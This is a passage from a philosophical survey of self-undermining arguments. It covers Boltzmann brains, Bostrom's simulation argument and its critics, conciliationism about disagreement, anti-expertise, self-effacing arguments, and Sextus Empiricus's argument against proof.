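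Elga then considers a harder case, in which the evidence is strong enough to favour LargeBB over SmallHuman. Other strange explanations, such as an elaborate conspiracy, a psychotic episode, or alien scientists who keep your brain in a vat, then become serious rivals. As in one version of the Labelscramble case, you should think that something is wrong without being confident about what it is. You should believe that you are a Boltzmann brain only if the evidence were much more probable on LargeBB than on any of these rivals. Elga finds this implausible, but says that the belief would be stable even then, because your reason for it would be how probable the evidence was on each hypothesis.

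The comparison between SmallHuman and LargeBB depends on a disputed rule for updating beliefs about who you are. Elga uses something like the Self-Sampling Assumption, which favours hypotheses on which a larger share of observers have your evidence. The rival Self-Indication Assumption favours hypotheses on which a larger number of observers do. Suppose a small universe contains 10 observers, one of whom has your evidence, while a large one contains a million observers, 1,000 of whom have your evidence, including 999 Boltzmann brains. The Self-Sampling Assumption favours the small universe by 100 to 1, because the share with your evidence is 1 in 10 there and 1 in 1,000 in the large universe. The Self-Indication Assumption favours the large universe by 1,000 to 1, because it contains 1,000 times as many observers with your evidence. If you start from even odds, you should be about 1% sure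 that you are a Boltzmann brain under the Self-Sampling Assumption and more than 99% sure under the Self-Indication Assumption.

Both rules have problems. The Self-Sampling Assumption seems to make the early extinction of humanity implausibly likely, and its results depend on who counts as an observer. Maggiani notes that the Self-Indication Assumption would have led a medieval peasant looking at a cloud to believe in Boltzmann brains, since universes full of them contain the most observers who see a cloud of that shape. This is a good reason to doubt the Self-Indication Assumption, or at least to doubt that modern cosmology causes the sceptical problem for people who accept that rule.

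### Being misled in some other way

Pittard agrees that you should not believe you are a Boltzmann brain. Your only reason to believe it would be that cosmologists have reported evidence for a universe full of them, and if you were a Boltzmann brain, you would know nothing about what cosmologists have reported. But he thinks strong evidence for such a universe could give you a reason to distrust your memory and senses.

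Suppose everything you read and remember indicates that cosmologists have overwhelming evidence that most observers with your experiences are Boltzmann brains. There are three possibilities:

- Most observers with your experiences are Boltzmann brains.
- Most are not, and cosmologists really do have this evidence, but it is misleading.
- Most are not, and cosmologists do not have this evidence. You are wrong about what they have found, perhaps because you are dreaming or because someone is deceiving you.

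If Center Indifference is true, you cannot accept that most observers like you are Boltzmann brains and still trust your memory. You also can't trust your memory if you are dreaming or someone is deceiving you. To avoid scepticism, you have to believe that the cosmologists' evidence is real but misleading, which gets harder to believe the stronger that evidence seems. If it seemed strong enough, a dream or deception could become the more likely explanation despite its low prior probability, as in Pittard's case of 100 coins that all landed tails.

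Pittard admits that the present evidence for Boltzmann brains is too weak to create this pressure. He imagines a future in which it is as strong as the evidence that there is more than one galaxy. Even then, people could reject the prediction on other grounds, for example by holding that consciousness depends on more than what happens inside a brain, or that God would end the universe before Boltzmann brains could form. Pittard addresses his argument to people who find these ideas less plausible than the idea that they are having an extremely realistic dream.

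Evidence about the distant future also probably can't become as strong as the evidence for galaxies. Astronomers can photograph other galaxies, but no one can check whether the energy of empty space will still be the same long after the last star has burned out. A model could fit every observation people ever make and still be wrong about that, so someone could believe it was wrong without thinking that cosmologists had made serious mistakes about what they had observed.

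### The standard model as an effective theory

Maggiani develops a similar idea in a 2025 proposal based on effective realism. This is the view that we should believe a successful theory only within a certain range of conditions, and expect a deeper theory to replace it outside that range. For example, physicists often treat a solid as a continuous substance, which works well down to the scale of atoms, about a tenth of a nanometre. Effective realists take the same attitude to quantum field theory, the theory behind particle physics, because it breaks down at extremely short distances.

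Maggiani suggests treating ΛCDM as an effective theory in time. It describes the universe well over the periods astronomers can study, but we have no reason to apply it to the roughly 10 to the power 10<sup>66</sup> years it would take for a Boltzmann brain to form. A deeper theory, which Maggiani calls a completion, could fit all our observations and predict a different future. Empty space might decay to a lower energy. The energy that drives the expansion might grow until it tore everything apart, or weaken until gravity pulled the universe back together. Cosmologists could then keep using ΛCDM without believing in Boltzmann brains.

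The comparison with particle physics is imperfect. Calculations in quantum field theory give infinite answers if physicists apply them at arbitrarily short distances, so the theory itself shows that something is missing. ΛCDM has no such failure at late times. Maggiani identifies a different breakdown, which is that observers in such a universe could not rely on their evidence for the model. That is not a reason to think the universe will behave differently. The better reason for caution is that nobody has tested the model over anything close to that length of time.

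The proposal also leaves open how likely it is that the right completion has many Boltzmann brains. Maggiani argues that any specific theory of this kind starts with a low prior and gains little support from the evidence, but accepts that all such theories together could have a substantial probability. To be confident that we are not Boltzmann brains, we would also have to assume that universes that produce them were improbable to begin with. Maggiani regards defending this assumption as part of the traditional debate about scepticism. The proposal would not help if scientists found Boltzmann brains nearby, where our theories should still apply.

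### Whether to reject models with many Boltzmann brains

Physicists still use the problem to test their models. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) considers a universe that repeats forever and requires each cycle to be short enough that ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that the sceptical argument, if correct, could help constrain cosmological models, but asks what probability, if any, you should assign to being a Boltzmann brain.

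*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the test is a mistake because the problem has nothing to do with particular models. In any universe, a person's experiences so far are compatible with both an orderly future and a chaotic one. The paper argues that without some initial preference for orderly patterns, people would have to conclude they were probably Boltzmann brains, even in a universe that had none. With a suitable preference, they would regard themselves as ordinary observers even if they knew their universe was full of Boltzmann brains.

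This would make Center Indifference false, since a preference for order would let you favour one observer over another with the same experiences. Whether to reject these models therefore depends largely on that principle. If you can reasonably believe you are the one ordinary observer among 1,000 duplicates, the number of Boltzmann brains is no objection to a model. Otherwise, a model in which most observers are Boltzmann brains cannot be true if your memories are reliable, and how much this counts against the model depends on how you should weigh universes with different numbers of observers.

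## The simulation argument

Chance is not the only thing that could produce huge numbers of observers with experiences like ours. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that advanced civilisations might produce them on purpose, by running detailed computer simulations of their own history. If a mind can run on a computer as well as in a brain, the people in these simulations would be conscious. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, concludes that at least one of three things is true:

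1. Humanity is very likely to die out before it can run such simulations.
2. Civilisations that can run them almost never run many.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The main premise rests on Bostrom's estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humanity would take at most about 10<sup>36</sup> operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. Such a computer could simulate a million of these histories every second. Suppose that only one civilisation in 1,000 becomes able to build one, that only one in 1,000 of those wants to simulate its past, and that each of these runs a billion simulations. There would still be about 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, so about 99.9% of people with experiences like ours would be in simulations.

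Bostrom uses a principle related to Center Indifference to conclude that we are probably simulated. His principle covers people whose experiences are broadly like ours, not just exact duplicates. Weatherson (2003) argues in *Are You a Sim?* that none of four readings of this principle supports the argument. Bostrom claims only a "substantial probability" that we live in a simulation.

### Evidence from the wrong world

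The estimates of computing power rest on physics, which people learned by observing this world. If this world is a simulation, the computers running it are in the simulators' world, and the physicist Max Tegmark objects that we know "essentially nothing" about that world.

Bostrom's conclusion only partly undermines its evidence, because only the third possibility, that we live in a simulation, casts doubt on our physics. If humanity is about to die out, the estimates of computing power are unaffected. But *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022) shows that even this partial conflict has an odd result. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the estimates hold in the simulators' world, if there is one, and thinks that if they do, there is a one in three chance that we live in a simulation. Even if she assigns the remaining 1% entirely to our living in a simulation, she has to think that if we do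 live in one, there is a 97% chance that our physics is right about the simulators' computers. That is very confident for a claim about a world in which she may never have observed anything.

David Chalmers, in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, replies that if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains ours. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, answers a similar reply. Simulators can make powerful computers seem possible just by giving somebody the experience of reading about them, without building any inside the simulation. People in a simulation could be sure that somebody was able to run one simulation, but Bostrom's argument requires enormous numbers of them. For all those people could tell, it might take a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate a single person. Birch seems right, because Chalmers's reply assumes that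 our world really can support simulations and does not just appear to.

### Selective scepticism

Birch's main charge is that Bostrom trusts some of our evidence and ignores the rest without a good reason. It concerns three claims that cannot all be true:

- We have good evidence about the physical limits of computers.
- We have no good evidence for anything that would show we are not in a simulation, such as that we have physical, unsimulated hands.
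- Our evidence about our own bodies is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computers.

Bostrom needs the first claim to show that there would be many simulations, and the second to justify treating us as if we had been picked at random from everyone with experiences like ours. He therefore has to reject the third, but most people are more certain that they have hands than they are of what a planet-sized computer could do.

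To illustrate the problem, Carlsmith imagines a television broadcast in which government scientists, who have always been reliable, announce that the stars are real and that there is no other life in the universe. They add that future computers will be able to run a billion simulations of the present, and that the government will run them, but that nobody in the simulations will have the same books on their shelves as you. If you believe the whole broadcast, you can look at your bookshelf and conclude that you are not in a simulation. To worry that you are in one, you have to believe what the scientists said about computers and doubt what they said about the stars or the books.

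Birch allows that, in unusual circumstances, you could reasonably doubt whether you were simulated and still trust your physics. If you knew that your world also contained a simulated person with exactly your experiences, you could doubt which of the two you were, but both of you would have the same beliefs about the same world. But if bananas looked a different colour to the simulated person, you could no longer be sure what colour bananas were. Simulators have no obvious reason to give people accurate physics, so Birch thinks that doubting whether we are in a simulation would mean doubting our physics too.

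### Instability and the evidence of other simulations

Lyle Crawford's *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013) raises a related problem, which Thomas's *Simulation Expectation* (2024) describes as a charge of epistemic instability. As in the geologist example, the conclusion undermines the evidence for it. A premise about computers supports the conclusion that we live in a simulation, but if we do, we have less reason to trust that premise.

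Crawford also gives a similar argument that we are freak observers, such as Boltzmann brains. We cannot be both simulated people and freak observers, so if the two arguments are equally good, neither can make its conclusion nearly certain. Crawford thinks both arguments fail, because evidence that simulated people exist is no reason to think that you are one.

An example from Thomas partly supports this. Suppose that people in an unsimulated world run 100 simulated worlds, people in each of those run 100 more, and no one in the last group runs any. About 99% of all the worlds contain no simulations, so finding simulations in your own world is evidence that it is not simulated. But this evidence may be too weak to change the conclusion. If you were equally likely to be in any of the 10,101 worlds, the odds that yours was simulated would be 10,100 to 1 before the discovery and 100 to 1 after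 it. You would still be right to think that you were in a simulation, but your reason would be your knowledge of how all the worlds were arranged, and Crawford can fairly ask how anyone inside one of them could know that.

### The repair by dilemma

Bostrom replies that the simulation argument, unlike traditional sceptical arguments, starts by assuming that things are as we believe, and then gives empirical reasons to revise some of those beliefs. This method is acceptable in general, since people often use a map to find a mistake in the map itself. But Bostrom's reply does not answer Birch, who asks why we should revise our beliefs about our bodies and not our beliefs about computers.

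Bostrom's reply to the charge of self-undermining is more promising, and takes the form of a dilemma:

- If we are in a simulation, the third possibility is true, whatever the physics of the simulators' world.
- If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound, and the original reasoning shows that at least one of the three possibilities is true.

The simulation argument concludes that civilisations die out, that they run few simulations, or that we are in a simulation. It can be defended without assuming that our physics applies to the simulators' world, but this defence proves less than it seems to. If we are in a simulation, the third possibility is true. If we are not, the third is false, and the evidence about computers shows only that civilisations die out, that they run few simulations, or that most people like us are in simulations and we are among the exceptions. Bostrom needs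 an indifference principle to make that last option improbable.

Birch argues that such a principle is harder to justify after the repair. If you hear that 60% of people carry a certain stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, you should be 60% sure that you carry it. But Birch doubts that you must still be at least 60% sure if only people without this DNA can count on hearing the true figure.

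For example, suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 60% or 10%, and carriers hear one of the two at random. If you hear "60%", you should be only 47% sure that you are a carrier. If carriers always hear "60%", then hearing it should make you 64% sure. The result depends on what people with unreliable information usually hear, just as the geologist's result depended on what a scrambled tape would show. Bostrom would therefore need to say how often simulators give people evidence that simulations take little computing power, which nobody knows.

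### Simulation or some other deception

Chalmers argues that the original argument works if our evidence about computer power is not heavily misleading. If the evidence is heavily misleading, he says, we are probably in a simulation anyway, because that is the most likely reason it would mislead us so badly.

The second half of this is doubtful, because our evidence could mislead us without anyone deceiving us. Perhaps brains do something that takes far more computing power than neuroscientists think, or engineers could never build a computer the size of a planet. Chalmers accepts elsewhere that simulations may take too much computing power. Carlsmith also doubts that simulation is the most likely way for the estimates to be wrong, and points out that the dilemma does not answer Birch's charge if the estimates are right.

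Even if someone is deceiving us, they may not be using a simulation. Birch mentions brains in vats and evil demons, and thinks it would be hard to rule these out without ruling out simulation too. As with the "fishy" hypotheses about the pill bottle, we can have reason to think something is wrong without having reason to settle on one explanation.

Carlsmith considers the idea that if we are in any situation as strange as a simulation, we should take other strange situations seriously too. He is willing to drop this idea, because simulation arguments might provide strong evidence that any such situation is probably a simulation. But that evidence depends on the claim that advanced civilisations could run huge numbers of simulations with few resources. If our evidence about computers is badly misleading, we lose that reason to think simulators are more likely than demons. Simulators might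 copy the physics of their own world, which would explain why we find evidence that simulations need few resources. But in that case the evidence is accurate, and the second half of the dilemma does not apply.

So the dilemma adds two possibilities to Bostrom's three: we might be wrong about computers, or something other than a simulation might be deceiving us. Someone who already thinks both are very unlikely can keep Bostrom's list, but the dilemma gives no reason to think them unlikely.

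### Carlsmith's two types of argument

Carlsmith thinks these difficulties come from using the premise about computers. He uses "Type 1" for arguments that treat the premise as probably true, and he reads Bostrom's original argument as one of them. A Type 2 argument leaves the premise out and only restricts which opinions a person can hold together. The restriction is that you can't give much credence to the idea that nearly everyone with experiences like yours is in a simulation but you are not.

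In Carlsmith's illustration, you wake up in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. According to a sign, there are ten people in such rooms, nine of them are simulated, and each has a different number, drawn at random. If you trust the sign, you should be 90% sure that you are simulated, since the 3 isn't evidence either way. Carlsmith thinks that the details of our lives, such as the books we own, are like the number. Assuming that simulated people outnumber others by 999,999 to 1, your credence that you are not simulated should be at most one in a million.

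According to Carlsmith, the same reasoning means you could not be confident of being an unsimulated human if most people who seem to live early in their civilisation's history were simulated squid-people, even though you can see that you have no tentacles.

As with Boltzmann brains, someone could resist the argument by counting facts about their surroundings, such as that the stars are real, as evidence. Carlsmith's reply resembles Avni's vat cases: if you learned that most people's brains were in vats, you could no longer trust your surroundings as you did before.

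A Type 2 argument does not undermine its own evidence, because it includes no claim about what computers can do. But it doesn't establish how likely we are to be in a simulation, since someone certain that few people like us are simulated could still satisfy Carlsmith's restriction. Anyone arguing against that certainty will probably appeal to physics and computing, and will then have to answer Birch's objection.

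### Thomas's expected ratio

Thomas offers a way to use the physics without assuming that it describes the simulators' world. He asks how many simulated people there would be for each unsimulated person *if you are not in a simulation*. On that assumption, your evidence about computers is sound. He then shows that the odds that you are simulated must be at least the expected value of this ratio, provided the rest of your evidence makes no real difference.

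In his example, you think that if you are not in a simulation, there is a 90% chance that nobody like you is, and a 10% chance that simulated people like you outnumber the others by 100 to 1. The expected ratio is (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 100) = 10. The relative weights are:

| | No simulated people like you | 100 simulated people like you for each unsimulated one |
|---|---|---|
| You are not simulated | 9 | 1 |
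| You are simulated | 0 | 100 |

The top row comes from what you think is likely if you are not simulated. The 100 comes from indifference, since simulated people outnumber the others by 100 to 1 in that column. The odds that you are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or about 91%, even though you began by thinking simulations were unlikely. Becoming confident that you are simulated does not undermine this reasoning, because you used the physics only to work out what would be likely if you were not simulated.

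Carlsmith thinks we can avoid this conclusion, but warns against keeping our ordinary opinions about what is likely if we are not simulated. In the example, to keep your credence in being simulated at 1%, you would have to think that if you are not simulated, the chance that so many simulated people exist is only about 1 in 10,000, not 1 in 10. It would be strange to become so sure of this without learning anything new about computers or what future people will want to do with them.

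Thomas admits that much depends on which people count as like you. Our universe seems vast and mostly lifeless, but simulators could save effort by making a small world that only looks that way. If we count only people whose universe really is vast, few simulated people may qualify, and the expected ratio falls. If we count everyone whose universe looks vast, people who know that theirs is vast have further evidence that they are not simulated. Thomas suggests that our evidence may include only how the universe looks, or that a high expected ratio may prevent us from knowing that it really is vast. Thomas has no compelling argument for the second suggestion.

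Thomas also leaves Boltzmann brains out of his calculation, which compares only simulated people with unsimulated people. He notes that similar arguments could make it more likely that you are a Boltzmann brain than an ordinary person. His result therefore gives the odds that you are simulated rather than ordinary, but it doesn't account for every other way you could be deceived.

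## Rules of reasoning that advise against themselves

A view about how to weigh evidence can also undermine itself, and the best-known example concerns disagreement. Suppose you and a friend split a restaurant bill and each work out the shares in your head. You get $43 and your friend gets $45. If your friend is as good at arithmetic as you are, the mistake is as likely to be yours, so it seems you should become less confident in $43. Fleisher's *How to Endorse Conciliationism* uses this case to introduce conciliationism, the view that you should move significantly towards the opinion of an equally competent person who disagrees with you. The opposing steadfast view is that you should often keep your original opinion.

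Philosophers disagree about conciliationism itself. Suppose Alma gives it a credence of 0.9. She meets Bento, who knows the same arguments and is just as good a philosopher but gives it 0.1. If she follows conciliationism and gives his opinion the same weight as her own, she should move to 0.5. She then no longer believes conciliationism, and she seems to have lost her reason to follow it.

This does not make conciliationism self-refuting. Fleisher points out that the problem exists only because conciliationism has competent critics, and that it would disappear if philosophers came to agree. Misleading evidence often prevents people from believing truths, so conciliationists might accept the problem. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, recalls once suggesting that they keep arguing for the view in the hope that everyone could one day believe it. He came to think this too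 optimistic, because critics also accuse conciliationism of being inconsistent.

### Elga's argument

Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, argues that conciliatory views give incoherent advice about disagreement and therefore "stand refuted". Alma and Bento come from Christensen, in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, where they also disagree about physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical. With a credence of 0.9 for Alma and 0.1 for Bento, the argument runs as follows:

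1. Conciliationism requires Alma to lower her credence in physicalism to 0.5.
2. Bento then tells her that he rejects conciliationism, so it also requires her to lower her credence in conciliationism to 0.5.
3. She now thinks it equally likely that the steadfast view is right and that she should have stayed at 0.9 about physicalism. It seems that she should compromise between the two rules: (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.7.
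4. But conciliationism required a credence of 0.5, so following it has led her to break it.

If Alma applies the same compromise to conciliationism itself, she gets a loop like the geologist's. Her credence in conciliationism rises from 0.5 to 0.7. She then gives its advice more weight, so her credence drops to 0.62, then rises to about 0.65, and so on. Christensen credits Matt Weiner with showing that such a series can converge. Alma's converges to the credence c that satisfies c = (c × 0.5) + ((1 − c) × 0.9), which is about 0.64.

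Christensen finds this solution odd, because the more weight Alma gives to conciliationism, the lower her final credence in it. He blames the compromise between rules, since conciliationism alone required her to move only to 0.5.

### Lewis's immodest methods

Elga exempts the rule from itself. He argues that people should conciliate about almost everything, but not about how to respond to disagreement. He builds on the philosopher David Lewis's 1971 paper *Immodest Inductive Methods*, which describes an inductive method as a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly you believe things. You can use such a method to estimate the accuracy of various methods, including itself. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival.

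Lewis compares methods to consumer magazines that review one another. If *Consumer Bulletin* reports that *Consumer Reports* is a best buy and that *Consumer Bulletin* is not acceptable, nobody can go on trusting *Consumer Bulletin* completely. Likewise, anyone who trusts a method that is not immodest should take its advice and switch to another. Immodesty is therefore necessary for stable trust, but it is not enough, because an unreliable method can also recommend itself, as when a fortune-teller looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable and sees the word "Yes".

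Lewis also gives a mathematical example. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn that contains balls of k colours. Rudolf Carnap had described a family of methods that give the probability that another ball will be of a certain colour as

(number of that colour drawn + λ/k) ÷ (number drawn + λ)

The number λ measures caution. With two colours and a single black ball drawn so far, setting λ to 2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the next ball is black, while setting it to 0 gives a probability of 1, or certainty. Lewis proved that, on one standard measure of accuracy, exactly one method in the family is immodest for any given sample. If all the balls drawn so far are the same colour, it is the reckless method with λ = 0. Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty and suggested reconsidering other assumptions, such as the measure of accuracy.

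An obvious objection is that Elga's exemption is arbitrary. Elga imagines that *Consumer Reports* rates itself the best consumer magazine, and a reader complains that the editors are rigorous about toasters and cars but make an exception for their own magazine. Elga thinks the complaint fails because any basic method has to be dogmatic about its own correctness to be consistent. He even suggests that people should be certain of the rule that tells them when to conciliate.

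Christensen accepts that Elga has a general reason for the exemption, but thinks the exemption leads to unreasonable beliefs. Alma would reach Elga's rule by the same kind of philosophical reasoning that led her to physicalism, and she knows such reasoning often goes wrong. To remain certain of the rule while equally good philosophers reject it, she would have to think, without evidence, that she was unusually reliable on this one subject or had been lucky.

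Lewis's argument does not require this certainty. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, points out that an immodest method has to rate its own results as accurate, which is different from certainty that it is the rational method. The exemption also gives Alma no advantage over Bento, who can exempt the steadfast view in the same way.

John Pittard defends standing firm about conciliationism for a different reason. According to Fleisher, Pittard argues that Alma respects Bento's opinion better by standing firm, since that is what Bento recommends. Fleisher replies that there are several ways to respect the spirit of conciliationism and that we need more reason to prefer this one.

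### Following a rule while doubting it

Elga's argument would also refute much weaker rules. Suppose someone thinks about a complicated question for ten minutes and reaches a conclusion. They then learn that many people, most of them smarter, have thought about it for a long time and have independently and unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. Christensen holds that the person who thought for ten minutes should become less confident. But someone who accepted this rule after ten minutes of thought could also learn that many such people reject it. By following the rule, they would become less confident in it. Since the rule is hard to deny, Elga's argument is probably flawed.

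The third step needs defending. Alma could keep her credence in physicalism at 0.5 while doubting conciliationism, the rule that requires that credence. She would then have followed the rule perfectly, so its requirements on her were not inconsistent. The argument also needs the principle that people's beliefs should fit their views about which beliefs are rational. Philosophers call a violation of this principle epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for weakness of will.

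Christensen proposed in 2013 that conciliationism and this further principle can both be correct even though Alma cannot satisfy both. Someone who has promised to be in two places at noon must break a promise, but this does not show that promises don't matter. By contrast, a false rule such as "Believe whatever the crystal ball shows" is wrong about what people should believe, even when they can easily follow it. On Christensen's view, Alma's situation shows that a true rule can conflict with another, and that it can require people to doubt that it is true if their evidence is misleading.

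Christensen argues that such conflicts also arise where no rule applies to itself. Suppose a person correctly proves a logical truth and then learns that she was drugged while doing it. The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in any logical truth, but she should clearly be less confident than that. Christensen says this does not excuse every inconsistency, because the conflicts all come from people assessing their own thinking.

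*Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* argues that akrasia can be fully rational, using an example that Sophie Horowitz adapted from Timothy Williamson. A woman throws a dart at a board where darts can land only at the crossings of an invisible grid. She can see roughly where it is, so her evidence leaves five crossings equally likely: the one it hit, at the centre, and the four next to it. She should therefore be 0.8 confident that it is at one of those four neighbours. But that much confidence is rational only if the dart is at the central crossing, and she is only 0.2 confident that it is. So she should be 0.8 confident of something and also 0.8 confident that she should not be that confident of it.

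The important question for Alma is whether Bento's criticism of conciliationism gives her reason to think that her credence in physicalism is inaccurate. Suppose they are equally likely to be right, and each person's inaccuracy score is the square of the gap between their credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). If they keep their credences of 0.9 and 0.1, one scores 0.01 and the other 0.81, an average of 0.41. If both move to 0.5, each scores 0.25, which is less inaccurate than that average. Alma therefore has a reason to conciliate even if she doubts that conciliationism is the right theory of rationality.

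If the measure is the gap itself, without squaring, the average is 0.5 either way and this advantage disappears. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy, and Christensen thinks the defence of akrasia should not depend on it. His simpler explanation is that learning that a belief is irrational usually matters because it suggests that the belief is wrong. A pilot who learns that she is short of oxygen should distrust her calculations, whether or not she has ever thought about rationality. But suppose a student learns from more experienced philosophers that rational people ignore evidence of their own fallibility. He may conclude that his cautious opinions are irrational, but he has no new reason to think they are mistaken.

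Dorst argues in *Evidence* that beliefs cannot be completely independent of beliefs about rationality. If your evidence could support "this is true, but I shouldn't be confident of it", a colleague's doubts might convince you that you shouldn't be confident without reducing your confidence. Dorst looks for a connection weak enough to let people doubt whether they are rational, but strong enough to explain why they should respond to disagreement. Christensen can reply that disagreement matters mainly as evidence of error. This seems right for the restaurant bill, where the worry is that $43 is the wrong amount.

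### Endorsing a view without believing it

Fleisher accepts that Alma should not believe conciliationism while so many competent philosophers reject it, but thinks she can still endorse it. Endorsement, as he uses the word, is the committed support researchers give a theory they are working on. They defend it, build on it and stick with it through difficulties, even if they think it is probably false. Their reasons can include facts about what is good for inquiry, for instance that the theory is easy to test or that few others are exploring it.

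According to Fleisher, the charge of self-defeat assumes that people must give up any theory they are not justified in believing, or that they must follow the rules of whichever theory they find most probable. Researchers who followed these principles would abandon promising ideas too soon, so he rejects both. Alma can lower her credence in conciliationism as far as the view requires and still defend it.

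This account explains well how philosophers can work on conciliationism, but it offers less guidance on how anyone should use it. Fleisher warns that nobody should design bridges or advise on public policy based on a theory they merely endorse. Two doctors who disagree about a dose need to know whether to change their minds, and knowing that conciliationism is worth researching does not help them. They may not need a theory, though. Fleisher notes that people who tend to conciliate without ever thinking about conciliationism have no belief in it to undermine.

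### Anti-experts

People can also have reason to distrust their own judgement even when nobody disagrees with them. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls someone an anti-expert about a claim if they believe it and it is false, or do not believe it and it is true. Egan and Elga prove limits on how strongly a person can reasonably believe that she is an anti-expert.

Suppose a woman has ten opinions about wine and gives each a credence of 0.9. She should expect 10 × 0.1 = 1 of them to be false, whether or not the opinions are independent. If she were also 80% confident that at least six were false, she would have to expect at least 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 false ones, which contradicts the first expectation. To be coherent, she can be at most 1/6, or about 17%, confident that six or more are false.

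The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an even simpler limit for a single opinion: someone who is more than 99% confident of a claim, and knows that she is, cannot also think there is a 5% chance that she is confident and wrong.

Egan and Elga advise revising one's opinions until one is no longer an anti-expert. Hunches that are usually wrong are evidence for the opposite answer, as with the geologist's instrument. Christensen gives the example of a drug that makes people get 90% of logic problems wrong while feeling perfectly clear-headed. Someone who has taken the drug should be confident that an argument is valid if it seems invalid to her.

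The encyclopedia's objection is that a person who believes only that she used to be an anti-expert has no reason to change what she believes now. This objection seems answerable, because she can treat her hunch like a reading from a faulty instrument and use what she knows about its errors without first accepting the hunch.

This method fails if the evidence concerns the opinion she ends up with. Suppose a machine scans her brain and turns on a lamp in another room exactly when her credence that the lamp is on is below 0.5. If she knows how the machine works and what her credence is, no credence fits her evidence, because the lamp is on if her credence is below 0.5 and off otherwise. She cannot be coherent, know her own credence and respect her evidence all at once, although each is a reasonable requirement. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real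 people, at least, are sometimes more rational if they believe they are anti-experts.

### Theories that discredit the method behind them

Philosophers and scientists often accept a theory because it explains the facts better than its rivals, for example by being simpler. This is called inference to the best explanation, or abduction. Suppose a psychologist accepts a theory of human thought because it is the simplest explanation of her data, but the theory implies that simplicity has nothing to do with truth. Woods, in *The Self-Effacement Gambit*, calls an argument self-effacing if changing our beliefs as it requires would undermine our support for one of its premises.

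His main example comes from logic. Ordinary logic is transitive, meaning that if A proves B and B proves C, then A proves C. Some logicians propose weaker logics in which this can fail. To make a good case for one, they have to show that it can still prove the results of ordinary mathematics, but the available demonstration uses transitivity. Anyone who adopts the weaker logic because of that demonstration can no longer rely on it, and so loses an important reason for the change.

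Woods concludes that people cannot rationally use a self-effacing argument directly to justify changing their beliefs. Ancient sceptics compared a similar procedure to climbing a ladder and then throwing it away, but the psychologist cannot discard her preference for simplicity while it is her only reason to accept the theory. If the theory also made surprising predictions that came true, she could appeal to those instead.

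Blocking the argument does not fully vindicate the old view, though. A rival is still better by the old view's own standards, which Woods regards as a serious fault and a possible basis for a new argument against it. He thinks the right response depends on how much we would lose by rejecting the beliefs in question. We use logic and mathematics to work out which theory is best overall, so rejecting all our beliefs about these subjects would mean giving up abduction. Woods thinks this loss is great enough to justify keeping those beliefs. We could still use abduction without our present moral beliefs, so moral realists get much less protection from pointing out that a debunking argument undermines itself.

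This defence of logic as a whole does not settle whether transitivity should be rejected. A weaker logic could still be correct, and its supporters could remove the difficulty by proving, without using transitivity, that the logic recovers ordinary mathematics. Woods expects that such a proof exists, but says that supporters are not entitled to assume so until they have given one.

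## Sceptical arguments that remove their own premises

Some sceptics have used arguments that look like the self-effacing ones Woods rejects. They argue that we cannot rely on proof or reasoning, a conclusion that seems to remove their grounds for their own premises.

### Sextus Empiricus on proof

Sextus Empiricus, a physician who lived around 200 CE, belonged to a school of sceptics called Pyrrhonists. They set opposing arguments on a question against each other until both sides seemed equally convincing. They then suspended judgement, which they said brought them peace of mind.

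In *Against the Logicians*, Sextus argues that there are no proofs. Many of his arguments attack definitions of proof, such as the Stoic definition of a proof as a true and conclusive argument whose premises reveal something unclear. His opponents, whom he calls dogmatists, ask whether his own argument is a proof. If it isn't, they say, nobody has to believe it. If it is, there is at least one proof and Sextus has refuted himself, apparently in the way that Mackie called pragmatic.

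Sextus replies that if his argument is not a proof, its failure does not show that there are any proofs, and that if it is a proof, its conclusion is true and there are none. But if the argument were a proof, there would be at least one proof and also none, so it can't be one. There may still be no proofs, just as Mackie's John may know nothing even though he cannot know that.

Sextus also suggests that his conclusion could allow one exception. People who call Zeus the father of gods and men don't mean that he was his own father, and similarly "there are no proofs" might cover every argument except the one that establishes it. This is consistent, but Sextus does not explain why his argument should escape the objections he thinks defeat all the others.

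He then accepts that the argument against proof may remove itself along with every other proof. A purgative drug leaves the body with the fluids it drives out, and a fire goes out when it has used up the wood. A sceptic can likewise discard the argument after using it, as someone who has climbed to a high place can kick over the ladder.

Scholars disagree about what Sextus concedes in these comparisons. Mark McPherran thinks Sextus accepts and even welcomes the charge of self-refutation. On this reading, the argument first persuades the sceptic, who later realises that it refutes itself. Castagnoli denies this and distinguishes self-refutation from self-elimination. People who refute themselves end up committed to the opposite of what they said (here, that proofs exist), while people whose argument eliminates itself are committed to nothing. The sceptic can then set the argument against the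 case for proof and suspend judgement.

Castagnoli's reading seems to fit the text better. Sextus says that even if the argument removes itself, this does not confirm that proofs exist. He also says that sceptics find the argument merely persuasive, and only for the moment, and that the opposing arguments are strong too. Renata Ziemińska objects that accepting self-elimination is an evasion that ends rational discussion. This seems too harsh if the argument loses only its status as a proof, since people often discuss arguments that are merely persuasive.

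The ladder comparison works only if the sceptic ends up suspending judgement. A climber who has reached the roof no longer needs the ladder, but the belief that there are no proofs would have nothing to support it once its premises were gone. Suspending judgement doesn't need such premises, but it does need the two sides to seem equally convincing, so a dogmatist who finds the case for proof much stronger has no reason to do it.

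### Hume's repeated checks

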